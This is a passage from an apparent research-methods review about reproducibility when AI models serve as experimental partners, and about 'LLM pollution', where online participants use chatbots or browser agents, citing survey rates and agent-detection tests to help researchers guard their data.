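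Conversations can still differ when the snapshot is the same, because a model can answer the same message in different ways. The company may also withdraw the snapshot, which would stop other researchers from repeating the study with it. Researchers can avoid that risk by using a model they can download and store. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran three such models on a computer with a single graphics card. The most capable models may not be available in this form, so researchers may have to choose between a partner that others can still use in ten years and one that resembles what people use today.

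In either case, researchers should publish the model's full instructions, its settings and all the conversations. If the model becomes unavailable, others can at least check what participants read and how the model responded to them.

### When participants use AI themselves

In online experiments, people may also ask an AI for help or have one take part for them. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) calls this "LLM pollution". In a study of human–AI interaction, it undermines the comparison between humans and AI, because some responses attributed to humans come partly or entirely from an AI.

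How often this happens depends strongly on where researchers recruit. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people about privacy and drones for *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). They found signs of AI use, such as pasted text, in fewer than 10 percent of participants from the recruitment platform Prolific but more than 80 percent of those from Amazon Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm which answers came from an AI, and they counted people who only used one to improve their writing.

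Ishowo-Oloko et al. and Makovi et al. both recruited participants on Mechanical Turk before ChatGPT was released. Repeating their experiments there now could produce different results simply because more participants use AI. However, participants may use AI less often in a game than in Xu and Malkin's survey, because choosing between two buttons takes less effort than writing an answer.

Suppose 20 percent of participants let an AI make their decisions, and this AI treats human and machine partners alike. If everyone else cooperates 10 points less with a machine, the experimenter will measure a penalty of only 8 points. In the human condition, 36 percent of pairs would include at least one AI (1 − 0.8²), although the experimenter had told everyone they were playing with people. The remaining participants might also react to how the AIs play, which could change the result further.

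Asking participants not to use AI may help. Xu and Malkin found no sign of AI use among 50 people on Prolific who had been asked not to use it, although this result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6 percent. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use but also lowered the quality of answers.

None of Xu and Malkin's participants used an agent, a program that can operate a web browser and complete a whole study without help. In January and February 2026, Rilla and colleagues tested nine combinations of language models and browser software and had each complete the same survey 40 times. Three cost nothing to run apart from electricity, and the others cost between $0.04 and $1.81 per survey. Human participants had received £0.75, so eight of the nine could have been profitable, not counting the cost of the computer and the time needed for setup.

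No single check reliably caught all nine agents. A common service for detecting automated traffic caught none of them. A checkbox that people could not see, but that agents might tick, caught between 3 and 100 percent of attempts, depending on the agent. The agents differed most clearly from people in their written answers. Chat between participants therefore gives experimenters useful evidence for detecting agents, much more than a record of game moves alone.

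Rilla and colleagues note that agents still seem rare on most recruitment platforms, but they warn that falling costs make current estimates a poor guide to the future. A short time limit, such as the 20 seconds per decision that Akata and co-authors allowed, might stop a participant from consulting a chatbot in another window. It might not stop an agent, since most of the agents tested filled in a text box within a few seconds.

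Anwar and Georgalos largely avoided the problem by having participants play at computers in a laboratory. This limits the number and variety of people a study can include, but a supervisor can see who is making the decisions. Researchers who need a larger online sample could also run some sessions in a laboratory, with the same game and pay. If the results differed, AI use and differences between the two groups would both be possible reasons.
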